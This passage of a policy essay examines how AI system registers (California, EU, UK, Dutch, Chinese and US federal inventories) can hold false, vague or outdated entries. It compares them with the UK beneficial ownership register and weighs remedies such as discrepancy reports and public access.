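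The answer changed in June 2026, when the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six systems in use. The prison service has three, which assess prisoners' needs, predict reoffending and guide decisions about parole. The state university system has two, one for supervising online exams and one for detecting AI-written work. The sixth looks for fraud in unemployment claims. The inventory also contains a tool still in development and a discontinued trial in which a chatbot reviewed job applications. Agencies had failed to report some of these systems the year before, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

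At least one of the six clearly counts as high-risk. The California Static Risk Assessment uses a prisoner's age, gender and criminal record to give a risk score from 1 to 5. A score of 5 excludes the person from the state's community re-entry programmes and leads to "High Control" supervision on parole. The prison service cannot change an automated score, and a prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported the criminal history. The legal definition names criminal justice, so it is hard to see how anyone who read it could leave this tool out. It is unknown whether the omission came from carelessness, a misreading or reluctance, but a clear definition was not enough to prevent it.

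Other cases are less clear. The department notes that the six named areas do not cover everything, including tax systems. Yet the state's cannabis regulator declared a tool that analyses images of packaging, saying that its decisions affect licensed businesses, although cannabis licences do not obviously belong to any of the six areas either. The inventory could have been different under the same law if the tax agency had been more cautious and the cannabis regulator less so.

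The department's follow-up could also shorten the list more easily than lengthen it. The department surveyed 182 agencies, excused seven and received answers from the other 175. It then interviewed those that had reported a high-risk system, asking whether the automated feature was switched on and whether it materially affected people. Six agencies, including the finance and transport departments, withdrew their declarations. Each agency made the final decision itself, and the six may have been right to withdraw. But the department did not put the same questions to agencies that had wrongly answered "no", and their systems could be added after the deadline only if the agencies came forward.

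One of the interview questions was whether the system's output led directly to a decision or fed into a fuller review. This suggests that in California, human review can count towards deciding that a system is not high-risk. The European Commission rejects that reasoning unless the system's own task is minor. The same tool, even if described honestly, could therefore be high-risk in Europe and missing from California's inventory.

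### The comparison with the 25% threshold

A provider that truthfully claims the exemption is in much the same position as a UK company that truthfully declares it has no registrable owner under the 25% threshold. Both claims are lawful, but they look the same as false ones.

An investigator can check a company's statement about its owners more easily than an operator's statement about its AI system, because shares can be counted. To establish that a tool materially influences decisions, an authority has to study how people use it and then argue about what "materially" means. The closest match in the PSC register is its vaguest ground for registration, "significant influence or control", which gives companies similar room to choose the answer that suits them.

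Company owners have to give up more to stay out of an ownership register lawfully than AI providers do to avoid a high-risk classification. An owner with 30% has to give up at least five percentage points, along with the votes and dividends that come with them. A provider writes the documents that define its system's intended purpose, so it may be able to avoid the classification by rewording them, without changing the system or its effects on people.

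A numerical threshold for AI, such as the number of people a system assesses each year, would be easier to check. But it would give providers a reason to stay just under the limit, and it would exempt systems that assess few people but can do serious harm, such as one that advises a single prison on parole. The AI Act's test is vague, but it is at least based on the risk of harm.

### A ranking tool described as "preparatory"

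Suppose a company sells software that reads 400 job applications and ranks them by suitability. A recruiter interviews the top 20. The company argues that its tool only prepares the decision, because a person chooses whom to hire.

This argument fails under the draft guidelines. Selecting job applicants is a listed use. A preparatory task may supply general information, such as the rules that apply, but may not evaluate the individual case, and a ranking evaluates every applicant. A human may never read the applications of the 380 people below the cut, so the tool has materially influenced the outcome for them. The company could not rely on the condition for narrow procedural tasks either, because the European Commission excludes tools that score or rank from it. The tool also profiles the applicants, which would make it high-risk even if it met one of the conditions.

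The entry in the EU database might reveal none of this. The company could give the intended purpose as "helps recruiters organise applications" and the condition as "preparatory task". Both statements are more vague than false, and the summary that might have mentioned a ranking is no longer part of the entry. An official would have to request the assessment or look at the product. The official could also check the company's advertising, because the legal definition of intended purpose includes it. If the company promised on its website to find the 20 best candidates in minutes, that would contradict the entry.

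Small changes to the tool make the answer less certain. If it only grouped applications by whether the applicant holds a driving licence, it would resemble the exempt tool that sorts school applications by grade. If it hid applicants without a licence, it would probably lose the exemption, because the exempt visa tool in the Commission's example must not filter out or hide documents. A tool that wrote a short summary of each application, without a score, would be harder to classify. What the summary mentions could easily affect who gets an interview, but a provider could honestly regard the summary as a general input. An authority and a provider might disagree about such a tool even after both had seen all the facts.

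### A general-purpose agent with a new task

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as reading emails, updating a spreadsheet and sending replies. Suppose a chain of shops buys one to process invoices. Months later, a manager tells it to read 200 job applications, reject the weak ones and invite the rest to an interview. The agent now has a listed use, although nobody has installed new software or signed a new contract.

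Who should have classified a system depends on how its developer presented it. If the developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help a developer whose advertising shows the agent screening applicants. On this reading, many general-purpose agents could be high-risk from the day they go on sale, and their developers would have to register them as such.

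If the developer did clearly exclude hiring in all its materials, the duty to register moves to the customer. Under Article 25, a customer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the obligations of a provider, so the chain would have to register the agent. A competitor that bought a ready-made ranking tool would have nothing to register, because it would be a private user.

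The chain could not easily claim the exemption by describing each step, such as opening a file or sorting a list, as a narrow procedural task, because the Commission assesses an agent's linked actions together. It might also struggle to meet its new obligations. The European Union's amending law requires the original provider to give a new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so the exclusion that makes the chain responsible can also leave it without the documents it needs.

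The manager would probably never ask whether the agent had become high-risk. The developer may have classified it carefully and correctly at launch, and any entry it made would still accurately describe the product it sold. But the register would contain no record that the agent is rejecting job applicants. The developer might be able to discover this from usage data, but it has little reason to look once it has excluded hiring from all its materials.

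## False, vague and outdated entries

A system can be registered in the right category and still have a misleading entry. Suppose a benefits office registers software that flags claims for possible fraud. The office writes in the entry that a caseworker reviews every flag before a payment stops, but nobody does. The office may have lied, or the official who filled in the form may have misunderstood how the software works. Or caseworkers may have reviewed every flag until the office cut its staff, and nobody updated the entry.

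The office can also mislead readers without writing anything false. It could write that "staff remain involved where appropriate", which no inspector could disprove. Or it could leave the field about human review empty, so a reader cannot tell whether there is no review, the question does not apply, or someone forgot to answer.

These five defects need different remedies:

| Defect | What could catch it | What would probably miss it |
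|---|---|---|
| Deliberate falsehood | An inspection of the declarant's records and daily work, or a tip from an insider | A check that the form is complete |
| Honest mistake | A warning on the form, a follow-up question, or a comparison with other records | The threat of a fine, since the declarant thinks the entry is right |
| Vague statement | A registrar who rejects wording that nobody could test | A check of whether the statement is true |
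| Empty field | Software that refuses a blank or asks for a reason | A check of the answers the declarant did give |
| Outdated statement | An expiry date, or a duty to reconfirm the entry | A check on the day of filing |

Some remedies replace one defect with another. If a form requires an answer in every field, a declarant in a hurry can type "N/A". If there is a fine for false statements, a cautious lawyer has a reason to make the entry vaguer.

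### Suspicious and false entries in the PSC register

Anyone can download the PSC register in bulk, so outsiders can search all of it for entries that look wrong. The campaign group Global Witness did so in *The Companies We Keep* (2018) with volunteer data scientists from DataKind UK. They combined more than ten million company records, including ownership data as of 1 March 2018, with other data such as lists of politicians and company officers. They then ran scripts to look for mistakes and suspicious patterns. Global Witness repeated the analysis a year later in *Getting the UK's House in Order*.

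| Companies that | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| state that they have no beneficial owner | 335,010 | 336,224 |
| have an owner who controls over 100 companies | over 9,000 | 6,711 |
| name a foreign company that probably does not qualify | 10,150 | 8,872 |
| appear to own themselves through a circle of companies | 328 | 487 |

Global Witness judged the 2018 data to be good overall, and 87% of companies had named at least one owner. None of the figures in the table counts proven falsehoods, and a company can truthfully state that it has no registrable owner.

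A company's statement that it has no owner is more suspicious when many companies with the same address or director make the same statement. At addresses shared by more than 100 companies, an average of 3% stated that they had no owner. At one business centre in Leeds, 95% of 1,157 companies did. A man with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion directed 761 companies that made this statement, though many were dormant. An investigator would have good reason to ask for the companies' share records, but the pattern does not prove that any one statement was false.

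Global Witness also scored companies on warning signs, such as an owner whom a court had banned from running companies or an address shared with a suspected money launderer. It found that 2,682 of about four million companies had at least three signs, which is few enough for people to look into. The group stressed that the signs do not in themselves indicate wrongdoing.

The size of a suspicious group also depends on how researchers define it. Tax Policy Associates put the number of companies that unlawfully name a foreign owner at about 50,000, roughly five times Global Witness's figure, partly because Global Witness counted only foreign owners from countries without a qualifying stock exchange.

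Global Witness found a small number of entries with impossible birth dates, including one in the future. These were probably typing errors, and Companies House has since added age prompts and menus to the form for new companies. Such checks catch careless errors, but a dishonest declarant can still enter a plausible false date.

An entry that looks impossible may still be correct. *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* (Jofre and Knobel, 2025) describes a company with 41 owners who each declared between 25% and 50% of the votes, a total of more than 1,000%. The paper calls the entry clearly inaccurate and recommends software that flags such sums. However, UK law treats people who have agreed to vote together as each holding all of their combined votes, so 41 members of such a group could lawfully produce the same entry. After software flags an entry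 like this, someone still has to ask the company whether it is correct.

Proving that an entry is false usually takes outside evidence. In 2018 British newspapers reported that a property company part-owned by Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, had stated when it was formed that it had no person with significant control. Hunt and his wife each held more than 25%, so the entry was false. Hunt's spokesman blamed an accountant's error, and Global Witness reported no allegation of intentional wrongdoing. A question on the form about the size of each shareholding would probably have prevented the false entry.

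Three other companies were far more suspicious. The Ukrainian bank PrivatBank alleged that its former owners had used fraudulent loans to move about $1.7 billion to the three companies, which the former owners denied. In 2017 all three companies stated that they had reason to believe they had no registrable owner. Early in 2018 two of them named a man with an address in Dnipro, where the bank has its headquarters. The register did not show whether he had just bought the companies or had owned them all along, which would make the earlier statements false, or whether he was standing in for somebody else.

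### Nominees

A nominee is a real person whom a company names in place of the real owner. Tax Policy Associates gives the example of an oligarch who controls a UK company through a Panamanian company whose shares are in his personal chef's name. The UK company must register the oligarch. If it registers the chef instead, the entry shows a real person's name, birth date and address, and the chef would pass a passport check. Only the claim that the chef controls the company is false, and disproving it could take a private contract, payment records or the chef's testimony.

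Tax Policy Associates, a think tank, alleges that the British businessman Douglas Barrowman has arranged for his companies to report a false owner, often an employee. This is not a court finding. Using a nominee to hold shares is legal in many countries, but if the allegation is right, the companies also concealed who controlled them from a register meant to reveal it.

Researchers look for nominees by counting how many companies each person appears to own. Jofre, of the transparency group Open Ownership, and Knobel, of the Tax Justice Network, analysed records of 5.2 million owners and 6.1 million companies and other entities. They found one person recorded as the owner of 1,296 entities and another as the owner of 1,064. The Tax Justice Network says such cases raise concerns about nominees.

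The person with 1,296 entities has links to an agent that sells "shelf companies", dormant companies that customers buy ready-made. The entries could be accurate if that person really owns the companies until somebody buys them, but they will be out of date if the buyer takes control and nobody updates the register. In 2018 the largest holder, a film-maker and entrepreneur who collected trade marks and internet domain names, had 1,193 companies and may well have owned them all.

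The count also misses nominees who appear for only one entity, such as a chef who stands in for one oligarch. Jofre and Knobel found that 88% of owners appear for only one. The register also has no unique number for each person, and the public sees only the month and year of birth. Someone who gives different addresses for different companies can therefore be counted as several people, and two people who share a common name can be counted as the same person.

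Global Witness noticed that only 31 owners controlled more than 100 companies each, while more than 800 directors each ran that many. It took this as a sign that the rules had forced companies with nominee directors to reveal more about who controlled them. That may be so, but the same figures could arise if some of these companies had listed nominee owners and used each one for fewer companies.

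### Promises and blanks in AI registers

There is much less evidence of lies in AI registers, but this does not show that lies are rare. Most published checks have compared entries with the instructions for filling them in, not with the systems themselves. Such checks are good at finding vague, empty and outdated entries.

The DARAT entry is detailed but out of date. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published it on 14 October 2022, and as of May 2026 its page listed no later update. To explain why the tool was developed, the entry reports that in tests officers' existing method graded risk correctly in only 47% of cases, by the definitions the developers chose for DARAT, and that an early version of the new model did 20 percentage points better. The entry also states that DARAT is "currently in a development stage", so a reader would conclude that the police are still building it. Pi and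 colleagues had to learn from other sources that it was on hold.

The missing impact assessment is harder to judge. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police promised it only for the period between the final design and first use, so they have not broken the promise if they stopped work before then. But the fields for the assessment's description and date contain only "N/A", so a reader cannot tell whether the police shelved the tool or put it into use without an assessment. An up-to-date status field would show which happened.

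The UK's rules make this kind of gap likely. A public body must update its entry after a "substantive" change, but it decides for itself what is substantive. The official examples that Pi and colleagues list are a pilot going into full use, new training data and changes to the surrounding process, none of which covers a pause. In China, a company must report any change within ten working days and cancel its registration within twenty working days of closing a recommendation service. An expiry date would be a simpler remedy. If the declarant did not reconfirm the entry every year, the registrar would mark it as unconfirmed, which it could do without knowing anything about the software.

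The PSC register had a similar problem with "not yet" answers. In 2018, eight months after the rules began to apply to them, 35% of Scottish limited partnerships, a type of business that had featured in several money-laundering scandals, stated that they had not finished finding out who controlled them. Across the whole register the figure was below 1%. The statement can be honest for a few weeks, but without a deadline a declarant can use it to avoid the question indefinitely.

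Peljto and colleagues report Esther Nieuwenhuizen's 2024 finding that only 5% of entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register included a fundamental rights assessment. Some organisations may have done an assessment without publishing it, and others may have judged that a simple tool did not need one. Oversight bodies and watchdog groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the published information was of limited use to them. Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana recommend that organisations explain why information is missing instead of leaving the field empty. An inspector can then check a stated reason, such as "we did no assessment because the tool only sorts post".

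### Checks of the American inventories

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made an early systematic check in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It compared 20 agencies' AI inventories for the 2022 financial year with the official instructions and found gaps or errors in 15. Of the 1,241 entries, 346 (28%) did not give a stage of development, and another 151 (12%) gave one that was not among the options, such as "FDA approved". Agencies had also included 277 research projects that the rules excluded, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

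Most of these problems seem to come from confusion. Agencies told GAO that staff had made errors or read the instructions differently, and officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs complained that none of the listed stages fitted their systems and there was no "other" option. A better form would have prevented many of these errors, but the same check would not have caught a false entry that was complete and plausible.

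The problems continued after the first inventories. GAO found gaps in the Department of Homeland Security's 2023 inventory. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on the tax agency (the IRS), auditors went further by interviewing officials and reading internal documents, and found tools for building criminal cases that were missing from the inventory. More than a quarter of the entries for the 126 active uses it listed did not explain how the AI was supposed to benefit the agency.

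The IRS inventory was probably out of date as well. It listed nine uses as retired and 14 as paused, but GAO suspected the true numbers were higher because of the upheaval at the agency in 2025. Staff cuts can stop a project and also remove the person who would have recorded that it stopped, and one research unit had lost 63 people who worked on AI. By June the IRS had not yet asked its offices for that year's updates.

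The 2025 inventories of all agencies together list more than 3,600 uses. Agencies labelled 445 of these "high-impact", which means they must report on safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lack some of this information. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a recount of the same data, found each of eight safeguard fields empty in about 71% of high-impact entries. The figures are compatible because Brookings counted uses in operation with any gap, while AI Analytics counted all high-impact entries field by field.

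Each of the eight safeguards has either 317 or 318 blanks, which suggests that agencies mostly skipped the whole block of questions. Software could easily have rejected entries that left the block empty. A blank does not mean that the safeguard is missing, however. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave less detail about its safeguards than the year before. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said the department might be taking the same care without describing it, but was less confident that it was.

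Sometimes an agency's other statements supply information that its register entry leaves blank. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the FBI had nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition, and had not completed the required impact assessments. The FBI's position is more worrying than DARAT's because the FBI was already using AI for these tasks.

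Entries can also change in ways that someone reading only the latest version would not notice. Agencies had until April 2026 to make high-impact systems comply with the rules or stop using them, and around that date several edited their inventories. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the riskier category, including FBI tools for sorting threats. The definition of that category had become narrower, so many of these changes may be correct.

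To follow such changes, readers need old versions of each entry and an identifier that stays the same when the name changes. Some agencies do not keep the identifiers that the rules require. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), also tells agencies to list a discontinued use as "retired" in the next inventory before they drop it, and never to reuse its identifier. A similar rule would have required the British police to report that DARAT had ended, if they had abandoned it. The rule could still miss a project on hold, because nobody has formally retired it.

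### The AI counterpart of the nominee

An AI entry can be complete, current and true, yet reveal little about where the risk comes from. Suppose two councils buy the same assistant from the same company. The first lets it read the housing waiting list and answer questions from staff. The second connects it to email and the payment system, and lets it refund tenants up to £5,000 without anyone's approval. Both councils write the product's name, the maker's name and "helps staff with housing enquiries". These identical entries are accurate, but they don't show that only the second assistant can send money to the wrong person.

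The councils left out the tools (the other software the assistant can operate), the permissions (what it may do with those tools without approval) and the model version (the exact release of the AI model inside the product). The maker could replace the model overnight with one that makes different mistakes, without changing the product's name. As with the chef, readers get a real name they can check, but it doesn't tell them what is in control.

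Existing registers do little to prevent such entries. The public part of a Chinese filing gives little more than the product, its maker and its purpose. Government Executive (2026) lists high-impact uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs under names such as "Forescout: AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement". That name identifies the product and suggests that it can act by itself, but does not specify what it may block or who can overrule it. Most American entries for 2025 do not explain how the system was developed, and GAO notes that a single use at the IRS may combine several models.

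The European database will have no separate fields for the model version, tools or permissions. Providers could not always fill in such fields anyway, since each customer may connect the product to different software. Peljto and colleagues also found that neither the Dutch standard nor one that nine European cities developed had a field for attaching a model card, a document in which developers describe a model's uses and test results.

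A company that registers a nominee such as the chef has made a false statement, but the councils may have answered every question on the form truthfully. If so, they could not be fined for false entries, and checking that the maker exists would not reveal a problem. The form has to ask about versions, tools and permissions before declarants can be held responsible for those details.

Those answers would go out of date faster than the name of a company's owner. A supplier may release several model versions a year, and a council can change an assistant's permissions in an afternoon. Some details could also help attackers, so the registrar might have to withhold them from the public. Software could send the current settings to the register automatically, which would prevent most outdated entries. Automatic reporting would be less effective against an operator that wants to hide a permission,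 because the operator also controls the reporting software.

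## Whether publication alone corrects the record

The cheapest remedy for false, vague and outdated entries is to publish everything and let readers find the errors. Open Ownership's *Verification of beneficial ownership data* argues for this in company registers because the more people use the data, the more likely somebody is to notice a contradiction. A registrar that takes this approach needs no inspectors and can open its register straight away.

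Publication corrects a false entry only if all of these conditions hold:

- readers can get the data, preferably all of it at once;
- somebody has information to compare it with;
- that person has a reason to look, and to report what they find;
- someone with power over the register acts on the report.

Some false entries escape correction at every stage. Suppose, using invented figures, that a register has 1,000 false entries and readers can search 800 of them. For 240 of those, someone outside the company knows the entry is false. Half of these people check the register and report the error, so the registrar receives 120 reports. It acts on a fifth of them and corrects 24 entries. If it acted on every report, it would correct 120 entries and still leave 880 uncorrected.

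### Access to the data

The PSC register is more accessible than almost any other, because anyone can download it whole. Global Witness argued in 2019 that people knew about the register's weaknesses only because the data were open. This is a fair defence of publication, since a closed register could contain just as many errors without anyone noticing.

Most registers in the EU were never this open. According to the anti-corruption research centre U4, Austria and the Netherlands used to charge the public for access and allowed searches only by company name. Their police had to use the same websites, so they couldn't look up which companies a suspect owned. Croatia's register required an electronic identity that only some EU countries issue, and Portugal's required a digital key that only people with a Portuguese tax number could get.

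On 22 November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ended the general right of access to company ownership registers. A 2015 directive had opened the registers to members of the public who could show a "legitimate interest", and a 2018 amendment had dropped that condition. A Luxembourg company and the owner of another company challenged the change after failing to get their details hidden, and the Court declared it invalid.

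According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), open access seriously interferes with privacy because an unlimited number of people can learn about an owner's finances, keep the information and pass it on. The Court accepted that fighting money laundering can justify even serious interference, and that public access helps. But it found that opening the registers to everyone intruded much further than the old rule, and that the extra benefit did not justify this. The Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the Court held that this difficulty did not justify giving everyone access.

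Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) disputes the balance the Court struck. It points out that registers don't list an owner's wealth and that owners can usually give a work address, and it calls the fear of kidnapping overstated. Open Ownership likewise knew of no documented harm from public registers. But harm could go undocumented, because a victim may never learn where a criminal found their name. The Court treated the exposure itself as the interference and did not require proof of harm.

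Transparency International EU reports that at least eight countries closed their registers to the public, including journalists, immediately after the ruling. Fourteen formally kept them open, but often charged fees, checked users' identities or limited downloads to one record at a time.

A 2024 directive has since made access depend on legitimate interest. Abbott Pugh (2026) explains in *Two months on* that the directive presumes this interest for journalists, civil society groups and academics who work on money laundering, and for people who may do business with the company concerned. According to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*, journalists, campaigners and academics should get general access to a register, without having to justify each search.

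EU member states have been slow to adopt the new rules. Transparency International Ireland's *TI tested access to beneficial ownership registers in 14 EU countries* (2025) reports that Ireland refused access in that year's test. Member states had to put the detailed rules into national law by 10 July 2026, and in September the Commission sent formal letters to 18 that had not reported doing so in full. Two months later, Abbott Pugh found new rules in force in only one of the 18, Austria, where officials must decide on an application within 12 working days. He found no new step in eleven of the others, although some, such as France and Luxembourg, already ran their own access schemes.

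Legitimate-interest access probably preserves most press investigations, but it is less effective at exposing nominees. The people who know that a company's registered owner is actually the real owner's chef are former employees, relatives and neighbours. They might look up a name out of curiosity, but few would apply for permission.

The privacy objection is much weaker for AI registers, whose entries describe software and organisations and contain little personal data beyond a contact name. Trade secrets and security are more likely reasons for secrecy. Public entries are not hard to obtain either. The UK's AI register has a search function and email alerts, and a reader could get through its eighty or so entries in a few days. China's Word files take more work because readers have to download and combine them by hand, but Pi and colleagues have done so. The exception is the secure section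 of the EU database, where outsiders will be unable to check entries from police and border authorities.

### Something to compare an entry with

Open ownership data have had some well-known successes. In 2018 Transparency International's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register to show that Andrej Babiš, then the Czech prime minister, was the sole beneficiary of two trusts that held shares in the conglomerate Agrofert. The European Commission confirmed a conflict of interest and suspended payments to his businesses, U4 reports. The UK register helped to convict a glass eel trafficker by showing that he owned 80% of a company linked to a shipment. In the OpenLux investigation, journalists collected Luxembourg's whole register and found dozens of foreigners with links to corruption, organised crime and tax crime.

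In all of these cases, the register was useful because the entry named the right person. These cases are good evidence that publishing accurate entries exposes wrongdoing, but they do not show that publication corrects false entries. If Babiš had registered a nominee, the same search would have found nothing.

Some owners respond to publication by leaving the register. In 2020, the year after Luxembourg's register opened, more companies closed there than opened, for the first time in the country's history. Global Witness also reported a sharp fall in new Scottish limited partnerships once they had to name who controlled them. The requirement may have deterred some criminals, or they may have moved to a country or type of company with weaker rules. The remaining entries could be more accurate on average even if nobody had corrected any of them.

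Readers who want to find false entries need outside records, such as land titles, lists of politicians or lists of shareholders. Shareholder lists are among the most useful, because owners usually have to be registered once they hold a certain share of the company. But EU law doesn't guarantee that these lists are public. According to Stinga and Zachariou (2026), in *European court decides on public access to shareholder information*, the Court of Justice held in September 2026 that EU company law does not require disclosure of information on all shareholders, including minority ones.

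Outsiders have far less to compare an AI entry with, because the operator usually holds the software, its test results and the records of how staff use it. Peljto and colleagues cite Busuioc, Curtin and Almada's warning that disclosure is open to manipulation when the provider controls what becomes visible. They also report that in Germany the same AI application sometimes appears on several government-backed platforms with different names and descriptions. A reader who notices the conflicting descriptions can tell that at least one is incomplete or wrong, but not which one.

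People who deal with an AI system are sometimes better placed than other readers to notice errors in its register entry. For example, a benefit claimant whose payment stopped overnight has some reason to doubt an entry that promises human review. But one case rarely proves how all claims are handled, and the claimant would first have to know that the register exists.

### Discrepancy reports from banks

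Errors survived in the PSC register even though people were looking up ownership information more than half a million times a month by 2019. Most of them presumably wanted to learn who owned a company and had no way to tell if the answer was wrong. Banks often can tell, because money-laundering rules require them to find out who owns their business customers.

Since January 2020, UK banks, accountants, lawyers and other regulated firms have had to tell Companies House when the PSC register conflicts with what they know about a company. Suppose a company applying for a bank account provides a shareholder agreement that gives Jane Carter 60% of the votes, but the register lists only her brother. The bank must file a discrepancy report, and Companies House can then ask the company to explain. EU law imposes a similar duty.

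Reporting by banks meets two of the conditions, because a bank has information of its own and a legal duty to report what it finds. It also covers companies that no journalist would investigate. But it misses companies that don't deal with a regulated firm, and it fails when a company gives the bank and the registrar the same false information, such as the name of a nominee whose passport and signed declaration may satisfy both.

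The check can also become circular. Regulated firms may use a register to confirm what their customers tell them, so a bank might accept the brother as the owner partly because the register lists him. The registrar would then receive no report and might take that as a sign that the entry is right. The bank's record is independent evidence only if the bank has checked another source, such as the share certificates.

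The number of discrepancy reports is a poor measure of success, because a rise could mean that the register is getting worse or that banks are getting more careful. A registrar would need to publish how many reports it received, how many were right and how many led to a correction. These numbers can differ widely, as they do for the reports of suspicious payments that the same firms file. Open Ownership reports that Dutch firms flagged 60,000 transactions as suspicious in 2018. The authorities considered 15,000 of them truly suspicious, and may have had the staff to investigate far fewer.

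### Someone to act on the report

Outsiders gave Companies House good information long before it could make much use of it. In November 2016, months after the first filings, Global Witness and other groups analysed 1.3 million companies and told Companies House about more than 4,000 with ineligible information. But Companies House could not yet question a properly completed form, and Global Witness was still finding thousands of suspicious entries more than two years later.

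Publicly exposing an error sometimes gets it corrected without any legal power, if the declarant cares about its reputation. A police force or a ministry might care, unlike a shell company, so public embarrassment could be more effective for a government AI register than it was for the PSC register. However, the DARAT entry stayed out of date even after Amnesty International UK reported that the tool was on hold.

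Readers of the UK's AI register can rate an entry and suggest improvements through a feedback form, but no regulator has to follow up. According to Pi and colleagues, a House of Lords committee said in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular reviews of its entries and some penalty for incomplete or missing ones.

### Who could play the bank's part for AI

An AI register could also use discrepancy reports if lawmakers could identify someone who learns about AI systems in the ordinary course of business, from a source other than the register. None of the candidates is as well placed to report discrepancies as banks are with company ownership registers.

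An AI company's customers know what they use its product for. A recruitment agency that lets a tool reject applicants could contradict a provider that registered the tool as "preparatory". But the agency would draw attention to its own conduct, and it may depend on the provider. Customers are more likely to report an error that puts only the provider at fault, such as a wrong model version.

Cloud hosts could catch false statements about a system's status. For example, a host could see that the account for a system registered as retired still processes 50,000 requests a day. But the host usually cannot tell whether a human reviews the results, and a duty to find out would require it to read its customers' data.

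Insurers have the best motive to check entries, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Companies that want cover also have a reason to describe their systems honestly, since an insurer may refuse to pay a claim if they lied. If an insurer learns that an assistant can make payments without approval, it could compare this with the register. However, many public bodies carry their own risks and buy little insurance, and companies might tell insurers less if they knew the information would reach a regulator.

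Independent testers see the most, like the New York auditors who knew of clients that had paid for an audit and then withheld it. A law could require testers to tell the registrar when their findings contradict an entry. The duty would have to apply to all testers, or operators would hire those who were exempt. Even then, some operators might stop commissioning tests, which would do more harm than good if the tests were making their systems safer.

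China already gives app stores a similar role. Some require a registration number before they list a new app and have removed apps without one. This checks for missing entries, not false ones, because a store can see that an app has a number without knowing whether the filing is true.

Of the four, testers seem best for claims about how a system performs, and insurers for claims about what it may do. Neither would cover small systems that are uninsured and untested, just as banks miss companies without accounts.

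### What Dutch officials and watchdogs said

AI registers also lack an obvious reader. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023) presented Nieuwenhuizen's interviews with six managers responsible for algorithms, seven people from oversight authorities and seven from watchdog groups, along with her analysis of five registers. The complaints were that the registers had no clear goal, no target audience, too little regulation and nobody to monitor them. The researchers call the result "schijntransparantie", or deceptive transparency.

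One interviewee recalled that the original goal was to let citizens verify that an algorithm did not discriminate unlawfully. The goal had since become "more transparency", which made it impossible to say what information an entry needed. A policy officer admitted that a debate with citizens sounded good in a guideline, but nobody quite knew how to hold one. Another interviewee said that organisations wanted a register but did not provide the means to maintain it, so it became a token gesture.

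Interviewees also saw benefits, including greater awareness of risks, better decisions and a "disciplining effect" on civil servants. Twenty interviews can show what kinds of experience people had, but not how common each was. The interviewee quoted on discipline was only predicting that the effect "would also apply to algorithms".

Peljto and colleagues report that Nieuwenhuizen later recommended writing register entries for intermediaries, such as oversight bodies and campaign groups, if the aim is outside accountability. This makes sense, since ordinary residents lack the time and comparison data to check an entry. But an entry for inspectors should contain test results and settings that would confuse residents, and most registers use a single template for both audiences.

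### The defence of unverified registers

The best defence of an unverified register is that filling it in can make officials think about their systems, even if no outsider reads the entries. An official who has to state a system's legal basis, purpose and risks may realise that nobody has thought about them. Nieuwenhuizen's later article, as Peljto and colleagues summarise it, found that registration makes civil servants reflect in this way, and called it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise".

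The Dutch competition and consumer regulator, the ACM, told the government website NL Digital Government that the national register had prompted it to update and expand its own internal list, and to ask whether its systems were up to standard. The ACM was praising a government project on a government website, and it didn't say whether it had changed or stopped any system as a result. Still, a fuller internal list is useful, because an organisation can hardly manage the risks of systems it has not listed.

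Van Vliet, who works for the Dutch police, studied six public organisations and found that some treated the register as a governance mechanism and others as "just an endpoint". In his account, an organisation lists its systems, classifies their risks, documents them internally, reviews the text, publishes it and keeps it up to date. Most of the thinking therefore happens before publication. If the benefit comes from that thinking, a compulsory internal register could provide much of it without publication. Publication would then add something only if officials thought harder because somebody might read the result.

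When the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers opened in 2020, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that the mere possibility of someone watching is enough to improve how a city uses AI. This would explain why a register might discipline officials even if few people read it, but the effect should wear off once officials notice that nobody asks about their entries.

Pi and colleagues offer the other defence, arguing that many weak entries can still reveal the shape of a sector. But some Chinese cities pay companies to register algorithms. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each one, so a cluster of filings there could partly reflect the subsidy. Pi and colleagues also say that they studied what registers could do and did not measure whether registers work.

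### The charge of false comfort

In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) replied to Floridi that an incomplete register can be harmful rather than modestly helpful. They compared such a register to security theatre, visible measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. When they wrote, Amsterdam's register had three entries and Helsinki's five, mostly for uncontroversial tools such as chatbots and parking control. Neither covered welfare or law enforcement, where algorithms had done the most harm.

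Even an accurate entry could mislead if the register omitted related systems. Amsterdam registered its own parking scanners, but not the commercial scanning vehicles on the same streets. It registered cameras that monitored social distancing during the pandemic, but not the police trials of facial recognition in the same places. A resident who read both entries might have concluded that there were no other cameras.

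Cath and Jansen also doubt that there are enough people to do the monitoring. In practice it falls to a few underfunded experts, campaigners and journalists, many of whom were investigating algorithms before the registers existed. A coalition of them won a court case against the Dutch government's system for detecting welfare fraud without needing a register, even though the government had revealed little about how the system worked.

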